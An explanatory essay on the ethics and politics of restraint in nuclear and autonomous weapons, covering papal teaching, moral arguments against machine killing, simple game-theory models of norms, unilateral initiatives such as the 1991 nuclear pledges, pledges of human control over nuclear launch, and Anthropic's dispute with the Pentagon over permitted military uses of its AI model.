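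Grisez had considered something similar and doubted that the United States could build such a deterrent without an all-out arms race. Sagan thinks that more accurate missiles and smaller warheads have changed this. Schelling would have recognised the danger in Sagan's proposal, since weapons that can destroy an enemy's missiles and leaders give that enemy a reason to shoot first. Sagan admits this danger and accepts it, but it may make the morally cleaner threat the less stable one.

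### Pope Leo XIV on deterrence and AI

Catholic teaching has moved towards the philosophers' conclusion. In 1983 the American bishops accepted deterrence on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. Pope Francis later condemned the possession of nuclear weapons. On 25 May 2026 Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, among the highest forms of papal teaching. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Maryann Cusimano Love (2026), who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, finds no difference between Francis and Leo on deterrence. She regards the bishops' position as outdated.

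Paragraph 194 of the encyclical describes the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence as "widespread yet erroneous". In 1987, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez recommended disarmament even though they expected it to make the West less secure. Leo goes further by disputing that deterrence is necessary. His claim is partly empirical, so it needs supporting evidence, unlike a purely moral prohibition. Paragraph 192 similarly describes dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as more effective than war at resolving conflicts. According to Love, Leo still accepts a narrow right of self-defence.

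On military AI, paragraph 198 states that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." The American bishops' conference (USCCB) summarises the three requirements in paragraph 200: people must remain accountable through a clear chain of responsibility, lethal force must stay under responsible human control, and the world must build a shared framework to curb the arms race. A government could meet the first two whatever its enemies did, but it would need other governments to build the framework.

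### Letting machines kill people

Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026) applies the encyclical to autonomous weapons in a guest post on the ICRC's blog. He is a Jesuit in training who has worked with communities affected by conflict in Nigeria. He argues that the decision to kill requires a conscience, an objection that better accuracy would not answer. A commander may authorise a machine's deployment, but when the machine strikes, nobody has chosen that particular death.

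The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made a similar argument about respect. A soldier who kills an enemy can at least recognise the enemy as a person and have a reason for attacking that person. If a machine chooses the target, Sparrow thinks, no one has that relation to the victim, and the attacker treats the enemy like vermin.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, examine the weak points in this view. Someone still launches the machine, so it's unclear why the human relationship disappears. Artillery crews and missile operators often know nothing about the people they kill either. Using a machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people do might show civilians more respect.

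Skerker and colleagues offer another objection, which is that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers under a "martial contract", but only to agents who can understand the value of a life. A machine has no life of its own to lose, so a soldier cannot pass the permission to attack on to it. This objection would stand even if machines won just wars with fewer deaths on every side, but they do not decide whether it outweighs the lives saved.

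Joshua Brand makes a related argument for a categorical ban in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (2023). Brand holds that a moral duty must bind everyone who could change places under it. A civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that the soldier could demand the same if their roles were reversed. Brand argues that machines can never change places with people in this way because they are not mortal, so no technical progress would make autonomous weapons acceptable.

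"Reciprocity" here means that people have equal standing under the same rules, not that one side may break a rule when the other does. Brand's ban would bind even a state whose enemy had already deployed autonomous weapons. The martial contract is a less secure basis for such a ban, since contracts ordinarily lose their force when one side breaks them. Both accounts also depend on treating the machine as a participant in the fight. If it is only a tool, the combatant is the person who launches it, and that person is mortal and could change places with the target.

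### How norms change what states want

Moral arguments affect wars only if governments act on them. The political scientists Nina Tannenwald and Richard Price have tried to show that governments do.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain it, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large lead for years afterwards, and it later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald therefore studied what officials said when they considered using nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. Their wish to remove it is good evidence that the norm constrained even officials who did not share it.

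Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, from the record of non-use. At first, leaders worried mainly about how allies and the public would react. Over time, more officials came to regard nuclear use as unthinkable for a civilised country. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American government hinted at a devastating response if Iraq used chemical weapons, but President George H. W. Bush had privately decided against a nuclear one.

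Officials usually had other reasons for restraint too. They doubted that nuclear weapons would help much against dispersed troops, and during the wars in Korea and Vietnam they had to consider how Moscow and Beijing would react. Tannenwald's documents are strong evidence that the taboo had some influence, but they can't establish how much.

Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) helps explain where such a norm comes from. Many new weapons caused outrage at first and then became ordinary, but poison gas never did, even though armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War. Price argued that gas is not uniquely cruel and that its reputation owes much to earlier politics. Governments had prohibited gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before armies had used them in a major war. Critics could therefore treat each later use as a violation, which helped create the revulsion that people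 now think led to the ban.

Price later found that campaigners against landmines succeeded partly by connecting mines to norms that governments already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians. Supporters of the nuclear ban have copied this approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes how they present nuclear weapons as a danger to people and the planet, rather than as essential to national security, which is the usual account. They hope that nuclear-armed governments will eventually want the weapons less.

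### Putting a price on violation

The arms-race game can include a norm as a violation cost, c, which is the moral, legal, domestic or reputational price of breaking it. This cost applies whenever a state arms, whatever its rival does. Subtracting it from both arming payoffs in the earlier table gives:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −3 |
| State arms | 5 − c | 1 − c |

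If the rival holds back, the state prefers restraint when 3 > 5 − c, so c must be greater than 2. If the rival arms, the state prefers restraint only when −3 > 1 − c, so c must be greater than 4.

| Violation cost | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Arm | Arm |
| Between 2 and 4 | Hold back | Arm |
| Above 4 | Hold back | Hold back |

Suppose c is 3. A state that arms against a restrained rival now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from holding back. But if the rival arms, the state gets −2 by arming and −3 by holding back, so it arms. A norm of this strength stops a state from arming to gain an advantage, but not from arming because it fears being left defenceless.

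A norm can therefore be real and still work conditionally. When c is 3, the norm stops the state from arming against a restrained rival in a single round, which it would otherwise do. When the state arms in response to the rival, violating the norm still lowers its payoff by 3. Rearming after a rival's violation therefore doesn't show that the state never cared about the norm. Nor does a long period of mutual restraint reveal whether c is 3 or 5, because both values produce the same behaviour until one side cheats.

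States usually have to guess what a rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3. Arming is worth p(5 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − c), or 4p + 1 − c. Restraint is at least as good as arming when p ≥ (4 − c)/2.

| Violation cost | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 25% |
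| 4 | 0% |

A stronger norm thus reduces the need for verification. Even a weak norm can help a reciprocal bargain. In the repeated game with cheating discovered after one year, a norm that reduces the payoff from arming by 1 each year lowers the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.5 to 0.25.

The calculation assumes that c stays the same when the rival cheats, which may be too generous. Allies and voters may forgive a government for answering in kind. If c is 5 for a state that violates the norm first but 3 for one that responds, restraint again depends on what the rival does. Humanitarian law is meant to prevent this by not allowing an enemy's breach as an excuse. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would reject the calculation altogether, since they did not think murder could be weighed against its benefits. In the model, their position corresponds to a c so large that no payoff could outweigh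 it.

### Why a simple line may hold better

Schelling favoured reciprocal limits, but he made one of the best practical arguments for absolute ones. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he observed that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Both sides will notice when someone breaks the simple rule. Under a threshold, each side has a reason to argue that its latest step was still below the limit. CNAS found that complete bans have generally survived war better than partial ones, which supports Schelling's argument.

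Technology can blur even the simple line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Sagan reports that the United States has put low-yield warheads on submarine missiles, and that strategists disagree about whether such weapons strengthen deterrence or make nuclear use more likely. A small nuclear explosion may do little more damage than a large conventional one, so a government that used a low-yield weapon could claim to have complied with a rule against disproportionate destruction, but not with a rule against nuclear weapons.

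Owuamanam makes a moral version of this argument, complaining that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can hide what governments are deciding. But a rule against machines choosing human targets is simple to state and harder to apply. Soldiers under attack can recognise gas or a nuclear explosion, but they may not know whether a person or a program selected them.

### Acting without the least willing state

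A reciprocal bargain needs the consent of the rivals it is meant to restrain, but states that want a prohibition can start without them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them still have not. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was open to every state and needed ratification by any 50, so no nuclear-armed state could block it. According to the *Treaty overview* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, only one state voted against the text, one abstained, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

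The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) bans the possession and use of nuclear weapons. It also forbids parties to help anyone else do what it prohibits, or to let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. It allows no reservations, so a state cannot join while keeping a right to retaliate in kind, as many states did when they joined the Geneva Protocol on gas.

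Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join the treaty in two ways. It can eliminate its programme first, then join and let an international authority verify that the elimination is irreversible. Or it can join first, take its weapons out of service immediately, and within 60 days submit a plan for their verified destruction. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties set a ten-year deadline for the destruction. A state that hosts another country's weapons must have them removed within 90 days.

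The treaty provides for verification, but a party's duty does not depend on what inspectors find elsewhere. Article 4 does not suspend a party's disarmament deadline if a rival keeps its arsenal. Nuclear-armed states could still protect themselves by agreeing to join on the same day. Their decision to join would then be reciprocal, but their obligations afterwards would not depend on each other's compliance.

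Other articles require parties to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land. These duties follow from the treaty's humanitarian purpose and apply even if no nuclear-armed state joins. At the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties agreed to create an international mechanism for helping victims but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

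### The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

The ICRC argues in its position paper that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, because no one will make another decision before it fires. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, its user may be unable to predict what it will attack. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

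People are especially difficult to target lawfully because their legal status can change within seconds. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands from one preparing to shoot. Some states understand a white flag as surrender and others as a request to negotiate. A wounded soldier may crawl towards the enemy to seek help. A machine that cannot recognise these situations could attack people whom the law protects, and a swarm of such machines might leave no survivors.

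Tanks and warships remain military targets for longer than civilian vehicles that soldiers use temporarily. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine, which has a distinctive sound and shape, with a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed. A weapon programmed to attack those trucks might hit similar ones carrying families away from the fighting.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed treaty language for talks in Geneva. It would ban, "in all circumstances", the development or use of weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The draft before governments already prohibited using weapons whose effects a user could not anticipate and limit. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and negotiators had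 removed a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked governments to add the prohibition and restore the rule.

This case for a ban rests on the risk of unlawful killing, so it would be weaker if a machine could reliably recognise surrender and injury. The ICRC mentions ethical concerns but leaves them out of its legal analysis. Anyone who wants to keep the ban even if such a machine is built also needs the argument from conscience or dignity.

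### Whether restraint invites exploitation

Critics object that a state which binds itself whatever others do tells its enemies that they can safely cheat. *Crisis Magazine* titled its review of the 1987 book *Just Say No* and, in the subtitle, called the book "the Catholic case for surrender". Governments make the same objection. Germany sent observers to the nuclear ban treaty's first meeting, but its delegation said Germany could not join a treaty incompatible with NATO's nuclear deterrence while facing "an openly aggressive Russia", according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*.

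The New York Review of Books adds that disarmament might not protect the innocent either. Small states could blackmail disarmed great powers, or angry voters could elect extremists who rebuilt the arsenal. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez conceded that the consequences might be bad but denied that this settled the matter. Their reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and a government responsible for millions of lives may reasonably doubt that.

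Sagan responds more practically to the fear that a disarmed world would be at the mercy of whoever rearmed first. He argues that states with strong conventional forces could still retaliate against the cheater. That may reassure the United States more than a small country beside a large rival.

Narrow prohibitions are much easier to defend. A state that obeyed the Red Cross rules could still use autonomous weapons against an enemy's drones, launchers and armoured vehicles, and weapons under human control against enemy soldiers. In the model, such a state loses less by holding back alone. If its payoff from doing so were −1 instead of −3, it would hold back whatever others did once c exceeded 2, half the earlier threshold. The same moral concern can therefore support a lasting rule against one way of fighting even when it is too weak to sustain complete nuclear disarmament.

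### Whether prohibitions bind only the willing

By 10 March 2026, 74 states had ratified or otherwise joined the nuclear ban treaty, according to the NPT Briefing Book. None of them has nuclear weapons, and most had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any, so critics can say that they gave up very little by joining.

Supporters reply that the ban on assistance and hosting adds something, and that stigma can affect states that never join. Price's history of chemical weapons makes this plausible. But the nuclear taboo that Tannenwald described developed decades before the ban treaty, so it cannot be evidence that the treaty works. At the 2026 review conference, the parties denounced "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference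 Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The treaty has not yet had a visible effect on the forces of nuclear-armed states, even if it is changing what their governments want.

Autonomous weapons may offer a better opportunity, because states could adopt a prohibition before armies depend on machines that target people. States did this with blinding lasers in 1995. The ICRC says that armies now use autonomous weapons against objects, not people. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Standard reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Owuamanam thinks someone may have crossed that line already, citing reports that an autonomous munition attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He also points out that the states building these weapons have used the consensus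 rule in Geneva to block negotiations. Other states could write a treaty elsewhere, but the main producers would probably not join it.

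## The case for restraint without binding treaties

Some people who want to avoid war do not want new arms treaties. Sceptics of arms control doubt that a hostile government will respond to restraint, and they rely on deterrence, national policy and the existing laws of war. Others, many of whom supported the old treaties before they collapsed, want one state to restrain itself first and see whether its rival follows, or want rivals to agree informally on how to behave.

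### Why sceptics distrust treaties

In *The Arms Control Delusion* (1987), Senator Malcolm Wallop and Angelo Codevilla, a political scientist and his former aide on the Senate intelligence committee, argued that arms treaties restrain only the side that means to keep them. In their view, an elected government presents an agreement as an achievement, so it is reluctant to accuse the other side of cheating and even more reluctant to build weapons in response. Codevilla thought the United States should defend itself, above all against missiles, instead of relying on Soviet promises.

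Some advocates of arms control accept part of this. In *No Losers*, George Perkovich agrees that cheating may be less risky for governments that face no rival parties, independent organisations or free press. He calls Russia's record "problematic". The Soviet Union built a radar that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but later corrected the violation. Russia deployed a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned, and it has used chemical weapons in assassinations. Michaela Dodge, now at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued in 2015 that the 1987 treaty had outlived its usefulness because Russia was breaking it.

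Sceptics fear that a norm constraining only one side leaves that side worse off than no norm at all, and the arms-race game shows how this can happen. Suppose one state would lose 5 by violating the norm, because its press and parliament would expose it, while its rival would lose nothing. The rival does better by arming whatever the first state does. The first state still holds back, since arming would give it 1 − 5 = −4, so it receives −3 and its rival receives 5. Without the norm, both would have armed and received 1. If the loss from violation were only 3, the first state would arm too, but it would receive −2, which is still less than 1.

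This result comes from a single round, in which the honest state cannot respond. In practice, that state can stop complying once it detects cheating, as the United States did when it left the 1987 treaty in 2019. Honest partners of the United States have been harmed too. Perkovich points out that the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran while Russia and Iran were complying.

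Sceptics also have an explanation for the treaties that worked. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree on arms control only when their relations are good enough that they do not need it. Jervis's account of the end of the Cold War gives this some support. Perkovich replies that pursuing limits can itself improve relations. But he also complains that American presidents usually win support for a treaty by promising money for weapons it does not limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington accused the Nixon administration of using arms talks to push Congress into "heavy additional arms expenditures".

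Sceptics who think treaties do little usually credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war. Each nuclear power expects devastating retaliation if it attacks another, whatever treaties they have signed. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the weapons or without the treaties. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, objects that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, so governments keep seeking more usable weapons and rehearsing limited nuclear wars. In his view, deterrence is meant to make war less likely "by making nuclear war more probable".

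### Existing law and new weapons

Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department from 2018 to 2021, presents the legal side of the sceptical case in *Law and Its Limits Left of Launch* (2021). He begins with the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion. The court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons and held that the ordinary rules on the use of force, including humanitarian law, apply to them. It thought that using them would generally break those rules, but said it "cannot conclude definitively" whether that holds when a state's survival is at stake.

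Ford reads this as permission. He argues that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, so a court that cannot find a prohibition has in effect found the act lawful. Other lawyers dispute that step. The judges split seven to seven on the passage, which passed only on the casting vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, who wrote separately that nobody should take it as leaving open the possibility of legality. Ford's description of what the nuclear powers themselves believe is better supported, since American, British and French policy all refer to similarly extreme circumstances.

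Like other critics, he considers the nuclear ban treaty unnecessary for states already bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also argues that the ban cannot be creating a customary rule binding on all states, because every state that relies on nuclear weapons has rejected it.

Ford says he wants to find a better route to a secure world without nuclear weapons. He thinks governments keep these weapons because they face real threats, so diplomats should work on those threats first. But the weapons are among the threats. According to Perkovich, China is expanding its missile force partly so that it can survive an American first strike, and American officials feel pressure to build up in response. If both governments wait for their security to improve before they disarm, they could wait a very long time.

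Ford took a similar view of autonomous weapons in a 2020 State Department paper. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and he thought autonomy might sometimes help soldiers obey that law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether using each new weapon would be lawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out such reviews as national policy.

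The weakness of these reviews is that each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Two states could apply the same law in good faith to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would know the other's reasoning. Existing law also does little to slow an arms race, because it sets no caps. Dodge and a co-author still consider some control over the spread of the most advanced AI systems very important, and they think any such scheme may have to treat the AI models as actors in their own right.

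### Osgood's graduated steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start reducing tension when neither superpower trusted the other enough to negotiate. He argued that fear led each side to interpret even a sincere offer as a trick, so one of them had to act first. He called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

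A state announces that it wants to reduce tension and describes its first step before taking it. The step should be small and easy for the rival to observe, and the state carries it out on schedule even if the rival promises nothing. The state invites a response but lets the rival choose what to do. If the rival does not respond, the state takes several more small steps before giving up. If the rival responds, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to exploit the opening, the state resists that move and then resumes its own steps. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so no single step puts its survival at risk.

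The same game shows why the first steps should be small. When both states arm, each receives 1 a year. A state that holds back alone for a year receives −3, which is 4 less than if it had armed. If the rival then also holds back permanently, each receives 3 a year instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the extra 2 a year from next year onwards is worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8 today. If the rival follows with probability p, holding back first is worthwhile when 8p ≥ 4, or p ≥ 50%.

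Suppose the state thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival wants mutual restraint. It should not take the full step, but it could test the rival with a step a tenth the size, which risks a loss of 0.4. Assume that a rival who wants restraint always responds to a small step, and that a hostile rival does so a quarter of the time to deceive. The chance of a sincere response is 40%, and the chance of a deceptive one is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. If the rival responds, the probability that it is sincere rises to 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, and the full step becomes worthwhile.

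If a hostile rival always matched small steps, observers would learn nothing from its response, and the probability would stay at 40%. So the steps must eventually involve a large enough sacrifice that a hostile government would refuse to match them.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had tried something similar in 1963. That June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon said that his country would stop building strategic bombers. The two governments set up a hotline and in August signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Etzioni acknowledged that the Soviet Union was probably going to phase out the bombers anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy spoke, so the gestures alone do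 not explain the agreements. And because the gestures led to a treaty, the episode supports unilateral steps as a way to start negotiations at least as much as a replacement for them.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest trial of this approach, at the end of the Cold War, involved tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant mainly for the battlefield. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-based tactical weapons and withdraw those at sea. *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) recounts that he said the United States would do this regardless of the Soviet reaction, but invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. Gorbachev made his own pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. President Nixon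 had also acted without waiting for Moscow when he renounced biological weapons in 1969.

Bush had reasons to hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The strategic arms treaty the two governments signed in July had taken nine years to negotiate.

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
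|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines | End production |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines | Destroy a third |
| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage and destroy a portion | Destroy half |
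| Tactical weapons on aircraft | No pledge | Offer to store them if the United States did the same | Destroy half |
| Strategic forces | Take bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert | Make further cuts |

Bush's order covered about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads on the ground, as well as the weapons at sea. He also stopped work on mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, and no treaty has produced deeper reductions. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) recommends the method for periods when formal talks face strong resistance, because presidents can use it without asking their legislatures.

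But neither side could check whether the other had kept its pledges. The pledges included no inspections or exchange of figures, and Western estimates of the original Soviet stockpile differed by thousands of warheads. Satellites could not count small weapons in storage bunkers or confirm that workers had dismantled them. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Russia replied that the pledges had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Neither government could prove its case without agreed evidence or a legal text.

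The pledges were also easy to reverse. The United States promised to keep tactical weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances", which the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* interprets as implicitly reserving the right to put them back in a crisis. In 2023 Congress ordered development of a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. The last Soviet tactical nuclear weapons left Belarus in 1992, but Russia said in 2023 that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons there again.

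These initiatives are strong evidence that rivals can make large cuts quickly without a treaty, but they took place in unusually favourable conditions. The Cold War was ending, and the American artillery shells in Germany had lost their purpose once the country reunified. Both sides were mostly giving up weapons they no longer wanted. The initiatives are much weaker evidence that a government would give up a weapon it valued, which is the harder problem with military AI.

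### Limiting what states do

A rule can also limit how states act without limiting their arsenals. Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams recommended this approach, known as behavioural arms control, in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (2023). It suits rivals whose forces are very different. An equal cap would let China expand to the American level, and an unequal one would keep China's arsenal smaller, but a rule against a dangerous manoeuvre can apply equally to both countries. It also suits computer code and other technologies that nobody can count.

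The American pledge of April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles is a good example of restraint without a binding treaty. Other states have made the same promise. A violation would be obvious, since destroying a satellite leaves a cloud of debris that many countries can track. The United States kept its missiles and gave up only one way of testing them.

Anna Péczeli's *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024) discusses two further proposals. Under the first, the United States, Russia and China would keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from each other's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of nuclear attack. Under the second, states would promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. Observers could monitor the first by tracking satellites. The second would be very hard to verify, so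 Péczeli suggests that states discourage violations by threatening to respond in kind.

She finds that these informal measures are quicker to negotiate than treaties, need no ratification and are easier to adapt when technology changes. But this informality also means that a government that discovers a violation may have to reveal intelligence methods to prove it, and even then has fewer legal remedies than under a treaty. States can also abandon a political commitment whenever their circumstances change.

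Limits on behaviour are also weak in a crisis, because a state can break a promise not to use a capability in minutes. Replacing destroyed missiles takes months or years, which gives a rival time to respond. Limits on behaviour are therefore better at preventing accidents and misunderstandings than at stopping a deliberate attack.

Nina Tannenwald drew on several of these ideas in *Life beyond Arms Control* (2020) to propose a global regime of nuclear restraint and responsibility. She expected the treaties between Washington and Moscow to keep weakening, and wanted to preserve the habits of restraint that had grown up around them, above all the practice of not using nuclear weapons. Under her proposal, norms and political commitments would take over some of the treaties' functions. Unlike the sceptics, she thinks governments have to maintain these norms actively, because deterrence alone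 will not.

Perkovich would begin with words and actions that test an adversary's intentions. For example, the United States could say explicitly that it accepts mutual vulnerability with China and plan its missile defences accordingly. He thinks domestic politics is the main obstacle, because leaders who expect to lose more at home than they gain abroad will not take such steps.

### Promises about nuclear launch

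The main informal commitment on AI is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball also quotes government statements from 2026 in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases and Russia called the decisive role of human judgement "an immutable constant".

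On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their command systems, including those that use AI, will remain under human control. It also asked them to explain how they put this into practice. The United States and Russia voted against it, although each says it already follows the principle. They were willing to state the commitment on their own terms but not to accept a standard set by other states.

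Leaders give up almost nothing by making these pledges, because no president wants a machine to take over the power to launch. In the terms of Osgood's method, a signature does little to distinguish a government that means to keep humans in charge from one that plans to automate most of the process, since both would sign.

The wording also leaves room for extensive automation. The 2022 pledge covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Yet in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's work and helped it analyse large amounts of data. If software filters the warnings and proposes the options, and a president has a few minutes to choose, it's unclear how much the human controls. Kimball warns that people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

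The Soviet Perimeter system shows that keeping a human in the decision to launch may guarantee little. If its operators had switched it on in a crisis, and it had then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would have passed launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. The officers would still have made the final decision, but with almost no information except what the system gave them.

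Outsiders would struggle to check even a precise pledge, because an inspector would need access to some of the world's most secret computer systems. A government that allowed that access might show its rival how to disable the systems.

The pledges may still be useful. Péczeli thinks declarations can slowly create expectations that make some practices unacceptable, which amounts to raising the penalty for violations. An official who opposes automating a launch system can cite the president's promise, and Congress has written a similar principle into American law. But Kimball considers national policies too easy to change. He wants states to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and not to use AI to select nuclear targets. Those rules are at least more specific than "human control", so governments would have less room to argue about what they had promised.

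### National rules on autonomous weapons

The American defence department has regulated autonomy in weapons since 2012 through Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. British policy, published in 2022, similarly calls for human involvement that suits the context.

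Such rules suit the sceptics because they bind a country's own forces without giving a rival any say. Militaries have good reason to follow them, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers. But a government can relax its own rules. The department could revise the directive without consulting Congress or any other country, and a rival cannot observe whether officials interpret "appropriate" strictly or loosely.

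The United States also tried to turn its national policy into an international norm. In February 2023 the State Department issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse it. The original draft included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the current version does not. Kimball reports that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants to adopt military AI faster. The United States has meanwhile resisted binding rules in the Geneva talks.

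### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can set limits too. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, did not allow the defence department to use the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between them. While these limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

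Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons need safeguards that do not yet exist. But he accepted that they "may prove critical" to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. His limit did not depend on rival states' actions, but it was weaker than a covenant-style constraint, which would rule the weapons out permanently, because it could end once the technology improved.

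The government objected mainly to a private company deciding how the military could fight. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the president and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty in military operations if it supplies essential AI and reserves control over lawful uses.

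The phrase "any lawful use" writes the sceptics' legal position into the contract by making existing law the only limit. Anthropic answers that the law can lag behind the technology. Amodei's clearest example is surveillance: the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His argument about weapons relied more on the risk of error. A legal use can still be unsafe, but the department would say its own commanders should judge that risk.

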